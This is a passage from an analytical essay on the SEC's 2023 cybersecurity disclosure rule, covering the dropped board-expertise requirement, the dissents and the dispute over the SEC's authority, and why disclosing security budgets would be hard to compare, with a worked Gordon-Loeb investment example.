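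The later study, Li, No and Wang's *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (2018), compared annual reports from before and after the 2011 staff guidance. Before the guidance, whether a company disclosed cyber risk at all was related to whether it later reported an incident. That relationship disappeared afterwards, and the researchers suggested that the guidance may have led companies to disclose cyber risk regardless of how much they faced. The length of the disclosure was also related to later incidents, but companies that expect to be attacked have good reason to write more, so this doesn't necessarily support the objection.

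The researchers tested whether the specificity of a company's disclosures was related to later incidents, measuring specificity partly by how unusual the wording was. The SEC reported no statistically significant relation, and it quoted the researchers as finding "no evidence" that disclosure gave hackers a roadmap. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because risk factors of that period were often generic, and companies had good reason to leave out anything an attacker could use. A study of what they chose to publish therefore provides little evidence about the harm that publishing the withheld details would do.

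The SEC had doubts about whether these findings applied to the new rule, because they came from voluntary disclosures and, in the later study, also from disclosures made under the 2011 guidance. Item 106 is mandatory and requires more detail about processes. The SEC also recognised that uniform disclosures might make it easier for attackers to identify the weaker companies. It relied partly on the requirements it had cut to reduce that risk, and thought some companies might strengthen their security because they would have to describe it. The studies are fair evidence against the claim that any added detail brings more attacks, but they did not test the effect of publishing a budget.

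### What a spending total would tell an attacker

Companies treat their security spending as sensitive. Wang and colleagues wrote that organisations often keep their security investment decisions and policies "closely guarded" to avoid exposing vulnerabilities. This is understandable for decisions such as which product to buy or which system to protect first, but it is harder to see how an attacker would use a single annual total.

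To break into Tolland, an attacker needs something like an unpatched server, a stolen password or an employee who will open the wrong attachment. Knowing that Tolland spent $6 million on security last year doesn't help the attacker find any of these. That figure is much less useful than the name of the firm that holds the backups, or an account of how Tolland responds to an intrusion. The SEC had good reason to remove details like those, but the same reasoning applies only weakly to total spending.

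A security budget total would be more useful for choosing a victim. If every company published its total in a machine-readable format, an attacker could divide each figure by revenue and sort the results. Tolland's $6 million is 0.3% of its $2 billion in revenue, down from 0.45% the year before if revenue was steady. Next to a rival that spends 0.5%, Tolland would look like the easier target. This drawback is real and hard to avoid, because attackers could use the same comparison that investors would need to notice Tolland's cut.

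A ranking of companies by security budget would probably be a poor guide for attackers. Annual figures are months old by the time they appear, and a cut in spending doesn't necessarily mean weaker defences. Attackers can learn more by scanning a company's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses and trying stolen passwords, because they find out straight away whether these work. Investors can't lawfully break in to check, so they would learn more from the budget figure than attackers would.

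This argument depends on the figure being a single total for a fairly large company. If Tolland had to disclose how it split its $6 million between monitoring, backups and staff training, an attacker could see where it was spending least. Even a single total can be revealing if it is very small, since a company that spends $150,000 a year on security almost certainly does not have its own staff watching its network through the night.

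The US government publishes cybersecurity budget totals for its civilian agencies, even though foreign intelligence services attack them constantly. The president's budget for fiscal year 2025 requested about $13 billion for cybersecurity at these agencies, and several earlier budgets listed the funding agency by agency. This is some evidence that officials consider the risk tolerable. It doesn't prove that the figures are harmless, because Congress has to approve the money, which gives the government a reason to publish that companies don't have.

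JPMorgan Chase has voluntarily disclosed its cybersecurity spending. In his April 2014 letter to shareholders, chief executive Jamie Dimon wrote that the bank would be spending more than $250 million a year by the end of 2014, with about 1,000 people working on cybersecurity. That summer, hackers stole contact details for about 76 million households and 7 million small businesses. The New York Times later reported that they had got in through a server on which the bank had not set up two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Hackers could not have used the spending total to find that server, nor could shareholders have learned from it that the server was unprotected. The bank evidently did not think publishing the figure had been dangerous, since Dimon gave a new one, nearly $600 million a year, in his April 2019 letter.

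*Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* examined 1,933 public companies from 2006 to 2018 and described disclosures of security investment as scant. The reasons it gave for companies holding back include that plaintiffs could use the disclosure after a breach to argue that the company had invested too little, and that shareholders might think it was spending too much. The disclosures studied were usually brief and lacked detail, so they were not necessarily budget figures.

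The researchers found that companies which disclosed security investments could then borrow and raise share capital more cheaply. To separate the effect of disclosure from other differences between companies, they used SEC staff letters commenting on companies' filings and security incidents at similar companies. The effect was larger where the disclosure was more specific and where more analysts followed the company. If investors had thought that these disclosures invited attacks, they would presumably have demanded a higher return.

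The study is only indirect evidence because it measured the cost of capital, not the number of later attacks. It also relied on mostly voluntary disclosures, and a company is more likely to discuss its security investment when that investment is substantial. A mandatory figure would also expose the companies that spend very little, which are the ones attackers would be looking for.

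## The dropped board-expertise requirement and the fear of steering companies

For reasons that had little to do with attackers, the SEC also dropped proposed Item 407(j), which would have made companies disclose any cybersecurity expertise among their directors. Critics predicted that companies would recruit expert directors just to have someone to name. Several extended the complaint to the rest of the rule, arguing that companies would treat the required disclosures as a list of practices to adopt.

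### What Item 407(j) would have required

A company would have had to name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise fully. The disclosure would have gone in the annual report and the proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before a vote on directors. The SEC thought investors might want it when deciding whether to own the shares and how to vote.

The SEC did not define expertise, because it can cover such different skills and tasks. It gave companies three criteria to consider:

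- work experience in cybersecurity, for example as a security officer, auditor, engineer or incident response manager;
- a degree or certification in the subject;
- other relevant knowledge, skills or background, in areas such as risk management, security architecture or planning for business continuity.

The list was not exhaustive, so companies would have had to decide whether, say, a former chief executive of a software firm qualified.

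Calling a director an expert can have legal consequences. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes directors liable for false statements in the documents that companies file to sell new securities, and it holds experts to a stricter standard for the parts they vouch for. The SEC therefore proposed a safe harbour from liability. Naming a director under Item 407(j) would not have made that person an expert for any legal purpose, increased that person's duties or reduced those of the other directors. Commenters on both sides largely supported this protection.

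Under the proposal, a company with no cybersecurity expert on its board would not have had to disclose that. The SEC's twelve questions about the Item included whether to require this disclosure and whether naming experts would deter them from joining boards.

### Bills in Congress and the Sarbanes-Oxley model

Senators had been promoting the idea for six years. In December 2015, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced the Cybersecurity Disclosure Act. According to LegiScan's *US SB2410* (2015), the bill would have had the SEC require companies to disclose whether any director had expertise or experience in cybersecurity. If none did, the company would have had to say which of its other security measures the people choosing board candidates had considered.

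The law firm Davis Polk, in *Congressional Bill Would Require Disclosure of Board-Level Cybersecurity Expertise* (2016), compared the bill to Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 407 requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, includes a financial expert and, if not, to explain why not. The SEC's rule under that section also requires companies to name the expert and gives that person a safe harbour, and Item 407(j) copied both features.

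But the SEC's draft was milder than either model, because a company without a cybersecurity expert on its board could have stayed silent. The comparison with audit committees is also imperfect. They need financial knowledge to oversee the company's accounts and outside auditor, but federal securities law gives no board committee a comparable job in cybersecurity.

Reed reintroduced the bill in 2017, 2019 and 2021, each time with sponsors from both parties, but it never became law. In the Congressional Record (2017), he stressed that companies would only have to disclose whether they had an expert. The 2019 version would have required the SEC to define expertise in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. NASAA (2021) endorsed the 2021 version.

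The two sides in the 2022 debate had already formed over these bills. Executives from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Society for Corporate Governance, an association for corporate secretaries and similar staff, testified at a Senate hearing on the 2017 bill, and both organisations later opposed Item 407(j). Reed's office recounts in *Reed Elaborates on the Importance of S. 536* that he answered the Society's witness with two supportive letters from the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders. The Council also supported Item 407(j).

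### The arguments over expert directors

The SEC lists 11 letters that supported the board-expertise requirement and 35 that argued against treating cyber risk as a special case for directors. Supporters said investors needed to know about the board's cyber expertise to judge how well a company could manage the risk. The Council of Institutional Investors wanted the information so that shareholders could "cast informed votes on directors". The need to vote was the best argument for asking about directors in particular, since shareholders elect directors but not the managers who run security.

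Some of the support for the board-expertise requirement came from organisations that train or certify security professionals, including the SANS Institute and ISC2. ISC2 wanted the SEC to recognise only accredited and certified professionals as experts. This would have excluded people with long experience but no certificate, and made ISC2's own certificates more valuable.

The most common objection was that directors need broad judgement more than specialist knowledge. A committee of the American Bar Association argued that boards face a changing range of risks and don't need "subject matter expertise in one particular type of risk". Tolland Freight, the hypothetical haulage company, also faces risks from fuel prices, road accidents and a shortage of drivers. Its nine-member board could not include a specialist in each, and a director who knows only security would be of limited use when the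 board discusses fuel.

In ten letters, commenters warned that there were not enough qualified people. If half of the roughly 7,300 companies that file on domestic forms wanted an expert, they would need to fill more than 3,600 seats, although one person could fill several. The biotechnology industry association thought smaller companies would struggle most. The Chamber feared that boards would become less diverse, because the cost of degrees and certificates keeps some people from advancing in cybersecurity.

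The SEC replied to the Chamber that its proposal would have required companies to disclose experts, not to recruit them. That is legally correct, but disclosure could still pressure companies to recruit. A company that names no expert in its proxy statement when most of its competitors do can expect a question about it at the annual meeting.

Other commenters worried that foreign governments might put directors named as experts under surveillance, or that hackers might try to embarrass them. The safe harbour offered no protection against either. But companies already publish their directors' business experience under Item 401(e) of Regulation S-K. An attacker could have found most former security chiefs in those biographies, so the new label would mainly have made the search quicker.

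The law firm Wilson Sonsini argued that adding cybersecurity experts to the board could reduce spending on a company's defences. The reduction would usually be modest. If Tolland paid a new director $250,000 a year out of its $6 million security budget, the money left for defences would fall by about 4%. A small company that spends $150,000 on security would face a harder choice. Investors would have had trouble telling whether either company had made this trade, because they would have seen the new director's name but not the security budget.

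Opponents suggested that a company could instead show its board's competence by identifying the outside experts the board relies on, saying how often the board meets with the chief information security officer, or listing the training its directors have taken.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency on investors' interests, also advised it to reconsider Item 407(j), though the committee supported the disclosures on risk management and governance. The committee approved its recommendation on the cybersecurity proposal unanimously on 21 September 2022, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Human Capital Labor Valuation, Security-Based Swaps* (2022). The Society for Corporate Governance (2022) said the committee's reasons were generally consistent with its own, and that the committee had raised the same concern about a proposal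 on directors' climate expertise. The committee's advice probably influenced the SEC more than another letter from a trade association would have, because the SEC had proposed the Item for investors' benefit.

Neither side offered much evidence on whether expert directors improve security. The SEC mentions one academic study, which Professor Lowry and co-authors submitted with their letter. The SEC quotes their statement that the findings "underscore the importance of understanding the role of boards in cybersecurity oversight", which does not mean that companies with expert directors suffer fewer breaches.

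The claim that expert directors improve a company's security would be hard to test. A company may appoint an expert because it has just suffered an attack, which would make expert directors look useless or even harmful. Or it may appoint one because it already takes security seriously and spends heavily on it, which would make the director look more effective than they are. A researcher would need security spending figures to separate the director's effect from that of the spending, and few companies publish them.

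### Why the SEC dropped the Item

The SEC gave two main reasons for dropping Item 407(j). It was persuaded that managers mostly design and run cybersecurity, and that directors with general skills often oversee them effectively, as they do with other technical matters. It also agreed that information about directors' expertise might not be material for every company. It concluded that investors could make sound decisions from the other disclosures, and that a company which thought it needed an expert director would probably say so under Item 106 anyway.

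The argument about managers is reasonable, but the one about materiality is weaker. Much of Regulation S-K requires information that matters more at some companies than at others, and the SEC could have limited the Item to companies with material cyber risks. It had also refused to add a materiality limit to the paragraph on board oversight, reasoning that if a board decides to oversee a risk, its oversight is material to investors. Given that reasoning, it is hard to see why the directors' ability to oversee cyber risk would matter only at some companies.

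The draft rule already let companies without a cybersecurity expert on the board say nothing, so investors lost less than it might seem when the requirement was dropped. They did lose a standard place to look for that expertise, especially in the proxy statement, which shareholders read before voting.

The SEC kept the equivalent disclosure for managers. Item 106(c)(2) covers the relevant expertise of the people responsible for managing cyber risk, "in such detail as necessary to fully describe the nature of the expertise", which is almost the same wording as in the draft requirement for directors. However, the rule refers to management positions and committees and doesn't require names, so it creates less of the personal exposure that worried opponents of Item 407(j).

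### When a disclosure list becomes a to-do list

Nine letters made a similar complaint about Item 106(b), the paragraph on risk management. They argued that companies would model their security policies on the topics the SEC listed rather than their own needs. The Chamber wrote that the SEC seemed to be trying to make companies take specific security measures in a field where it had no expertise. The New York Stock Exchange feared that the topics would become "de facto minimum standards", and that managers would base decisions on perceived norms rather than on what suited their business.

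Jerry Perullo, a professor who supported much of the proposal, thought small companies would download "reams of boilerplate policy" that had nothing to do with how they worked. This version of the complaint is especially plausible because a company with three people in its technology department can acquire a fifty-page policy in an afternoon and improve its disclosure without improving its security.

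The best evidence for the complaint came in a letter from four academics, Jayanthi Sunder, Isabel Wang, John Jiang and Musaib Ashraf. It described a 2021 study by Ashraf of what companies wrote about cyber risk after the SEC staff issued guidance in 2011. The companies' descriptions became less distinctive and closer to the guidance's wording, although shareholders found distinctive descriptions more informative. The study shows that companies copy the SEC's language even when the guidance is not binding. But it measured what companies wrote, and they can change their wording without changing how they protect their systems.

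The SEC answered that the rule's purpose was "to inform investors, not to influence whether and how companies manage" their cyber risk. It also removed a list of risk types, such as fraud and extortion, from the text so that nobody would read the rule as prescribing policy. On governance, it wanted to avoid pressuring companies to adopt "specific or inflexible" practices or organisational structures.

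The SEC also dropped a proposed requirement to disclose how often the board discussed cyber risk, to make the rule less granular. The frequency was one of the few items in the draft that called for something close to a number, and companies could have felt pressure to raise it. If Tolland's board discussed cyber risk twice a year and a competitor's did so every month, Tolland could have matched the competitor's disclosure by adding ten short agenda items a year, even if its directors learned nothing from them.

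In its economic analysis, the SEC conceded that the rule might change companies' behaviour anyway, since they "might devote more resources to cybersecurity governance and risk management" so that they could disclose those efforts. The SEC counted this as both a benefit, because it could make attacks rarer and less damaging, and a cost, which could weigh more heavily on small companies. It did not estimate either. It also accepted that a company's share price might fall if investors thought its processes were weak, which would give managers an incentive to strengthen them or at least to describe them more favourably.

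A rule can have effects that are not its purpose, so there is no contradiction here. Any disclosure that investors care about will probably influence managers, who know that investors are reading. It is more useful to ask whether companies improve their security overall or only the parts that appear in filings. The rule could plausibly cause either, and the SEC had no data to predict how much of each to expect.

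### The vote and the dissents

The commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two. Chair Gary Gensler and Commissioners Caroline Crenshaw and Jaime Lizárraga voted for it, while Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against it (SIFMA, *SEC Open Meeting July 26th, 2023*, 2023). The vote split along party lines, with both Republicans opposed (Mitchell, *SEC holds firm on essential elements of new cyber rule*, 2023).

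Two members of the majority connected the rule to Reed's campaign. In *Improving the Quality of Cybersecurity Risk Management Disclosures* (2023), Lizárraga thanked Reed for his bill and argued that without set topics, companies could "cherry-pick" what they disclosed. Crenshaw's *Statement on Cybersecurity Adopting Release* (2023) cited a letter from Reed and six other senators that supported disclosing directors' expertise. She called the disclosure about managers an important first step and said the SEC should continue to consider a disclosure about boards.

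Peirce's dissent, *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers* (2023), centered on the objection that the rule would steer how companies manage cyber risk. She acknowledged that the SEC had trimmed the proposal, but thought the final rule still looked like "a compliance checklist for handling cyber risk" that the agency was not qualified to write. She worried that companies might spend money on complying with the SEC's rules and imitating each other's disclosures instead of on fighting attacks as they saw fit.

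One commenter estimated that the proposed rule would cost each company $22,300 to $37,500 a year, which gives some idea of how large this diversion could be. The SEC thought that estimate was probably far too high for the final version. Even $37,500 is less than 1% of Tolland's security budget, but it is 25% of a $150,000 budget, so Peirce's concern is much more serious for small companies. Nobody estimated the additional cost of changes that companies might make to look like their competitors.

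Peirce also expected the SEC to interfere more over time. Once it could see how every company handled security, she wrote, "the temptation to micromanage their operations will only grow". She pointed to the SEC's settlement with the games company Activision Blizzard, in which the agency used a requirement about disclosure controls to criticise the company's response to workplace misconduct. One settlement doesn't prove that the same will happen with cybersecurity, but it shows how the SEC can use a reporting rule to judge how well a company manages what it reports on.

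At the meeting, Peirce asked whether companies would hesitate to change their security procedures after describing them in a public filing. Erik Gerding, who directed the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, replied that the rules were not meant to affect when companies updated their procedures, and that companies could do so at any time as long as they gave investors the yearly information. Because the filing is annual, Tolland could replace its outside security firm in May without publishing a new description until the following year. The fear that companies would avoid changing their procedures is therefore less persuasive than the fear of imitation.

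Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Final Rule*, objected that the SEC had raised cybersecurity above risks that probably matter more to most companies' share prices, such as losing customers, failing to develop products or supply problems. He said investors would get something like the résumés of the people who manage cyber risk, but nothing comparable for those other risks. He called it arbitrary to single out cybersecurity without explaining why it was more material.

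The SEC did explain why cyber risk had grown, citing companies' dependence on electronic systems and the rising number and cost of attacks. It did not compare cyber risk with the risks on Uyeda's list, so his criticism has some force. But the SEC had singled out particular risks before. Since 1997 it has required companies to publish figures on any material exposure to changes in interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices.

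### The dispute over the SEC's authority

Three commenters, the National Retail Federation, the trading firm Virtu and an association of drilling contractors, argued that the SEC had no authority to regulate cybersecurity disclosure. The federation said the SEC could require only information closely related to a company's value and financial condition. It also accused the SEC of trying to take over responsibility for the country's cyber safety, which Congress had not given it.

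The SEC relied on the wording of the securities statutes. The Securities Act lists facts that companies must disclose when they sell securities, and lets the SEC require other information it considers "necessary or appropriate in the public interest" or for protecting investors. The Exchange Act gives it similarly broad power over regular reports. The SEC also cited *Natural Resources Defense Council v. SEC*, a 1979 decision in which an appeals court said that Congress had chosen to rely on the agency's discretion instead of "casting disclosure rules in stone".

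The SEC also relied on ninety years of practice. On the first registration form, in 1933, companies had to state how long they had been in business, which was not on the statute's list of disclosures. Later rules covered risk factors, dealings with insiders and the board's role in overseeing risk. Congress had amended the securities laws many times without taking away the SEC's power to require such disclosures. The SEC added that some information is vital to investors even though it "does not directly relate to a company's value and financial condition".

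Peirce thought this last step went too far. She argued that a reasonable investor cares about financial returns, so the SEC should require only disclosures that matter financially. Without that limit, she said, it could demand information on an endless list of fashionable topics. The retailers' federation made a related constitutional argument, that Congress may not give an agency unlimited power. The SEC replied that requiring disclosures to be "necessary or appropriate" for investors was a sufficient limit, and that it had followed this standard for nearly a century.

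The SEC had the stronger argument about past practice, because the federation's limit would have put many long-standing disclosures in doubt. Peirce was right that "the public interest" by itself excludes very little, but the SEC did not need such a broad reading for most of Item 106. The rule focuses largely on material risks, and a serious attack can plainly reduce a company's value.

### How the objection would apply to a budget

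The SEC's account of the comments does not mention anyone raising the steering objection against budget disclosure. It is fairly safe to infer that a budget requirement would have drawn the same complaint, probably in a stronger form. To copy a competitor's process, a company must work out from a few paragraphs what the competitor does. A spending figure needs no such interpretation. Analysts could divide it by revenue and publish an industry average within days, and that average could easily become the kind of unofficial minimum the New York Stock Exchange feared.

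To match the rival that spends 0.5% of its revenue on security, Tolland would have to raise its budget from $6 million to $10 million. If it had been neglecting its defences, the pressure might do some good. But it could also spend the extra $4 million on software it doesn't need, or relabel $4 million of ordinary technology costs, such as network maintenance, as security. The published figure would rise by the same amount in each case.

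The pressure could also push spending down. Shareholders of a company that spends 0.8% might ask why it needs so much more than its competitors, even if it holds far more sensitive data. A list of topics is less likely to have this effect, because nobody is likely to criticise a company for having too many processes.

Pressure to spend more on security might benefit the public. Breaches also harm customers and business partners, so a company that considers only its own losses may spend too little, and the SEC acknowledged that better security at one company could reduce the harm to others. But the SEC had just told its critics that it did not intend to influence how companies manage cyber risk, so it could hardly have defended a budget requirement as a way to make them spend more. It would have had to show that investors needed the figure regardless of its effect on spending, and Peirce would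 have had good reason to question that need at companies like Tolland, where security spending is a tiny part of total costs.

The fear of steering companies may also help explain why the SEC dropped the item on capital allocation. When it narrowed Item 106(b), the SEC acknowledged concerns that the rule could unintentionally affect companies' decisions about "risk management and strategy". The dropped item asked whether cyber risk shapes business strategy, financial planning and capital allocation, which fits that concern better than the fear of attackers. But the SEC never connected the concern to this item, so this is only a plausible reading.

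## Why the SEC refused to require numbers, and what a budget would show

The SEC explained why it would not require companies to publish measurements of their cyber risk, but it never had to explain why it left out security budgets. In two related decisions in 2023, it dropped the draft item on capital allocation and turned down several commenters who wanted companies to report numbers.

### The capital allocation item

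The SEC argued in 2022 that the draft item, which also covered strategy and financial planning, would help investors judge whether a company was likely to become more resilient or more vulnerable. A security budget would also help them judge this, because a company that cuts its security spending may not suffer for it until a year or two later.

Security Boulevard's *Communicating Cyber Risk to Investors* (2022), a mock annual report drafted to satisfy the proposal, suggests what disclosures investors could have expected. The imaginary company wrote that "capital is allocated on an annual basis" to keep its risk posture "optimal", and that a risk measurement tool helped it "demonstrate effective return on investment for its cybersecurity spend". The passage gave neither the return nor the spend. A company that had just halved its security budget could truthfully have published much the same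 sentences.

Investors therefore probably lost little when the SEC dropped the item. Still, it would have raised the subject of money in every annual report, and the SEC staff who review filings could have asked companies for more detail.

The SEC explained its other cuts to Item 106(b) but gave no reason for dropping this item, which it had set out in full two pages earlier. It may have feared steering companies, or it may have thought the item overlapped too much with Item 106(b)(2), which still requires companies to disclose whether cyber risk has materially affected their business strategy. Item 106(b)(2) does not, however, mention financial planning or capital allocation.

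### Who asked for numbers

The SEC named five commenters who wanted companies to measure their cyber risk or explain how they measured it, and four of them sold products for doing so.

BitSight sells daily security ratings, calculated from data it can collect without access to a company's internal systems. BitSight (2022) asked the SEC to add "quantitative, objective, risk-based metrics" to the descriptions in Item 106, including ratings by independent firms. It argued that investors can learn what a company intends to do from a description, and that measurements would help them see how well the company is doing it.

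BitSight gave two examples of companies that had benefited from openness. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, suffered a ransomware attack in 2019 and published information about its backups, its insurance and the estimated cost of the attack. Equifax, a credit bureau, had a severe breach in 2017 and later began publishing a yearly security report comparing its programme with those of other organisations. These examples show that a company can publish detailed security information without obvious harm. But both companies had just suffered serious attacks and had reputations to repair, so they had more reason than most to volunteer it.

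BitSight also complained that companies' disclosures about "cybersecurity investment, policy, and readiness" varied greatly, but it did not ask the SEC to require investment figures.

The SEC grouped BitSight, SecurityScorecard and Kovrr together as commenters who wanted companies to quantify their exposure through independent risk assessments. In a letter on a related SEC proposal for investment advisers, SecurityScorecard called itself "the global leader in cybersecurity ratings". Kovrr sells estimates of what cyberattacks could cost a company, and was BitSight's commercial partner. InsuranceNewsNet's *BitSight and Kovrr Announce Financial Quantification for Enterprise Cyber Risk* lists annual security budgeting among the uses of their joint product.

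Safe Securities (2022), which also sells risk measurement software, addressed spending more directly than BitSight. It wanted companies to explain how they prioritise security investments, and whether they rely on intuition or on statistical methods such as Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a risk by running thousands of randomised scenarios. It also suggested that boards should question the return on security investment. But it did not ask companies to disclose how much they spent.

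The remaining commenter was the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. According to the SEC, the foundation wanted the agency to set metrics for companies to measure their systems against, but did not specify any. A few weeks before the proposal, Montgomery (2022), one of the foundation's senior staff, had argued that companies should cover cyber risk in the yearly assessments of financial controls they make under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He thought this would show investors "which companies are prioritizing cybersecurity".

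The FAIR Institute, which promotes a method of expressing cyber risk in dollars, also wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler in January 2022, before the proposal. The institute's *SEC Proposes Rules for Faster, More Defensible Cyber Risk Reporting* recounts that it asked him to make companies disclose their top cyber risks in financial terms, arguing that this would help determine "the adequacy of risk mitigation measures". Investors need more than an estimate of losses to judge that. If Tolland Freight, the hypothetical haulage company, published an expected loss of $20 million a year, investors would know that it faced a serious risk, but not whether it was spending $6 million or $600,000 to reduce it.

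These requests call for caution because a rule requiring independent measurement would have turned thousands of public companies into potential customers for the firms proposing it. That commercial interest does not make the requests wrong.

### The SEC's reply

The SEC was "not persuaded" that it should require risk quantification or other metrics. It wrote that commenters "did not identify any such metrics that would be appropriate to mandate". It limited this judgement to the present and accepted that companies and investors might use such metrics in the future.

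For "similar reasons", the SEC also declined to require companies to disclose whether they had independent security audits, whether they followed the National Institute of Standards and Technology framework, or whether they assessed risk continuously or periodically. None of these disclosures would have involved a number, so the SEC seems to have been concerned about more than measurement. Its concerns probably included the lack of any practice common enough to impose on every company.

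BitSight could fairly have replied that it had identified a metric, its own kind of rating, and that there was some evidence for it. ProgramBusiness' *Study Finds Significant Correlation Between Cybersecurity Ratings and Incidents* (2022) describes research by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, which BitSight released in October 2022. The research found that BitSight's overall rating and thirteen more specific measures were correlated with cybersecurity incidents.

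The SEC did not explain why ratings were unsuitable. One likely difficulty is that each rating firm uses its own method, so two firms can score the same company differently. The SEC would have had to approve a method or let companies choose the firm that gave them the highest score.

Companies also had little experience comparing their security spending with the results. Business Wire's *75% of Security Pros Use or Will Implement Cyber Risk Quantification* (2022) reports that in a survey of security professionals by Kovrr and the SANS Institute, only 4% of respondents measured the effectiveness of their risk management against their security spending. Kovrr stood to gain from a low figure because its products could fill the gap, but even if the true figure were several times higher, most companies would have had no such measure ready to publish.

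The SEC was answering requests for measures of risk and performance, so its reply was not a rejection of budget disclosure. A budget measures what a company spends on its defences, and a company can usually work out some version of it from its own accounts without hiring a rating firm. If a commenter had proposed requiring budgets, the SEC would have had to decide whether a budget was a metric fit to mandate, and it might well have refused for reasons it never had to explain.

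### Why security budgets are hard to compare

American accounting standards do not define security spending, so each company decides what to count. This matters most for costs that serve several purposes. Tolland's $6 million covers its security staff, their software and the outside firm that tests its systems. Suppose Tolland replaces its ageing network equipment in the same year for $8 million. The new equipment is harder to break into, but Tolland would have had to replace the old equipment anyway. It could reasonably count none of the $8 million as security spending, or a quarter of it.

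If Tolland counts a quarter and adds its $1 million premium for cyber insurance, its security budget becomes $9 million, the same as it reported the year before, so readers won't see the cut of a third. Tolland can do this without inventing any costs, just by changing which ones it includes.

Outsourcing causes a different problem. One commenter told the SEC that most, and possibly all, public companies rely on outside providers for some of their security. Much of this protection comes bundled with other services. If Tolland moves its dispatch system to a large cloud provider, part of the monthly fee pays for the provider's security staff, but the invoice probably won't show how much. If Tolland then needed two fewer security employees of its own, its reported budget would fall even if the system had become safer.

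Companies in different industries also count different things as security spending. A bank may include the cost of detecting stolen credit cards. A software company employs engineers to fix security flaws in the products it sells, and could count their salaries as either security or product development. Tolland has neither cost, so comparing its budget with theirs as a share of revenue would reveal little.

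Timing can distort the figures too. A company that buys $10 million of security equipment could report the full amount in the first year, when it pays, or $2 million a year for five years. An investor who didn't know which method the company used could mistake the drop after a large purchase for a cutback in security.

### How a safer company can spend less

A strict definition would remove some of these problems, but the company with the lower budget could still be the safer one. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the standard economic model of how much a company should spend to protect a given set of information. In their model, the amount depends on how likely a breach is without the spending, how much a breach would cost, and how far each extra dollar reduces its probability.

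In the model, security spending benefits a company by lowering its expected loss, which is the probability of a breach multiplied by the cost of the breach. The first dollars usually reduce this loss more than later ones do. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later explanation of the model, describes this as the point where the expected marginal benefit equals the marginal cost.

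In a simple version, the probability of a breach in a given year is

v / (az + 1)

where z is the amount the company spends, v is the probability of a breach if it spends nothing, and a measures how effective each dollar is. If a breach would cost L, the company should choose z to minimise its total expected cost:

vL / (az + 1) + z

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best amount to spend:

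z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

This formula applies when avL is greater than 1. Otherwise, the first dollar spent would save less than a dollar, and the company should spend nothing.

A retailer with a 40% chance of a breach that would cost $50 million has an expected loss of $20 million if it spends nothing on security. If its value of a is 0.000001 per dollar, the first $1 million it spends halves the probability of a breach to 20% and reduces the expected loss by $10 million. After it has spent $3 million, the probability is 10%, and a fourth million would lower it only to 8%, reducing the expected loss by $1 million. The retailer does best by spending about $3.47 million, which lowers the probability to 8.9%.

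An insurer faces the same 40% chance of a breach and the same $50 million loss as the retailer, but each dollar it spends on security is four times as effective, so a is 0.000004. Perhaps all its data is in one modern system, while the retailer has a dozen old ones from companies it has bought. The best amount for the insurer to spend is about $1.99 million, which reduces its chance of a breach to 4.5%. It spends 43% less than the retailer and is half as likely to be breached.

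Two companies can also have the same budget and very different risks. Suppose a publisher's systems are so outdated that money spent on protecting them achieves almost nothing (*a* is about 0.0000000634). The publisher's best budget is also $1.99 million, but it would still have a 35.5% chance of a breach.

| Company | Effectiveness of each dollar (a) | Best spend | Probability of a breach | Expected loss after spending |
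|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 0.000001 | $3.47 million | 8.9% | $4.5 million |
| Insurer | 0.000004 | $1.99 million | 4.5% | $2.2 million |
| Publisher | 0.0000000634 | $1.99 million | 35.5% | $17.8 million |

An investor who saw only the budgets would rank the retailer as the best protected and could not tell the insurer from the publisher. To rank them correctly, the investor would need to know how effectively each company spent its money. A description of a company's systems and the people who run them might give some indication of this, so there is a reasonable argument for process disclosure. But the descriptions under Item 106 are usually too general to estimate a from.

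The figures in this example are invented, and nobody can precisely measure a company's value of *a*. The example also assumes that all three companies have chosen the best budget. In practice, a company may spend $1.99 million because its finance department refused to approve more.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two broad types of formula, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. In the example, the retailer spends about 17% and the others about 10%, all well within that limit. Later researchers constructed cases in which the best amount to spend is 50% or more, so investors could not safely treat 37% as a ceiling when judging a published budget.

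The model also treats the threat as fixed, although attackers can respond to a company's defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) added an attacker who chooses how much to invest in the attack. The company's optimal spending was then generally well above that in the original model, and it could jump suddenly as the initial vulnerability of the company's systems changed. If real companies face similar jumps, two that look nearly alike from outside could have good reasons for very different budgets.

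### Studies of spending and breaches

US hospitals have been useful for studying whether security investment prevents breaches, because they must report many of them. Corey Angst, Emily Block, John D'Arcy and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Contrary to their expectations, they found that having more security technology did not directly reduce breaches. The technology helped more at hospitals that had built it into their daily routines than at those that had adopted it largely for show.

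*Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), by Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson, had more encouraging results. Organisations that invested before suffering a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested in response to one. Voluntary investments also had more effect than those made under outside pressure, which weakens the case that budget disclosure would improve security by shaming companies into spending more.

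Neither study measured total security budgets in dollars, and hospitals differ from most public companies. But both suggest that when and how organizations invest in security matters at least as much as how much they spend, and a yearly total would show only the amount.

Studies of security budgets would face the same problem as studies of expert directors, because an attack can lead a company to spend more. BitSight noted that Equifax did so after its 2017 breach. Researchers can address this by comparing each company's spending with its later breaches, but they need several years of figures from the same companies. Few companies publish these figures, which is one reason the evidence is thin.

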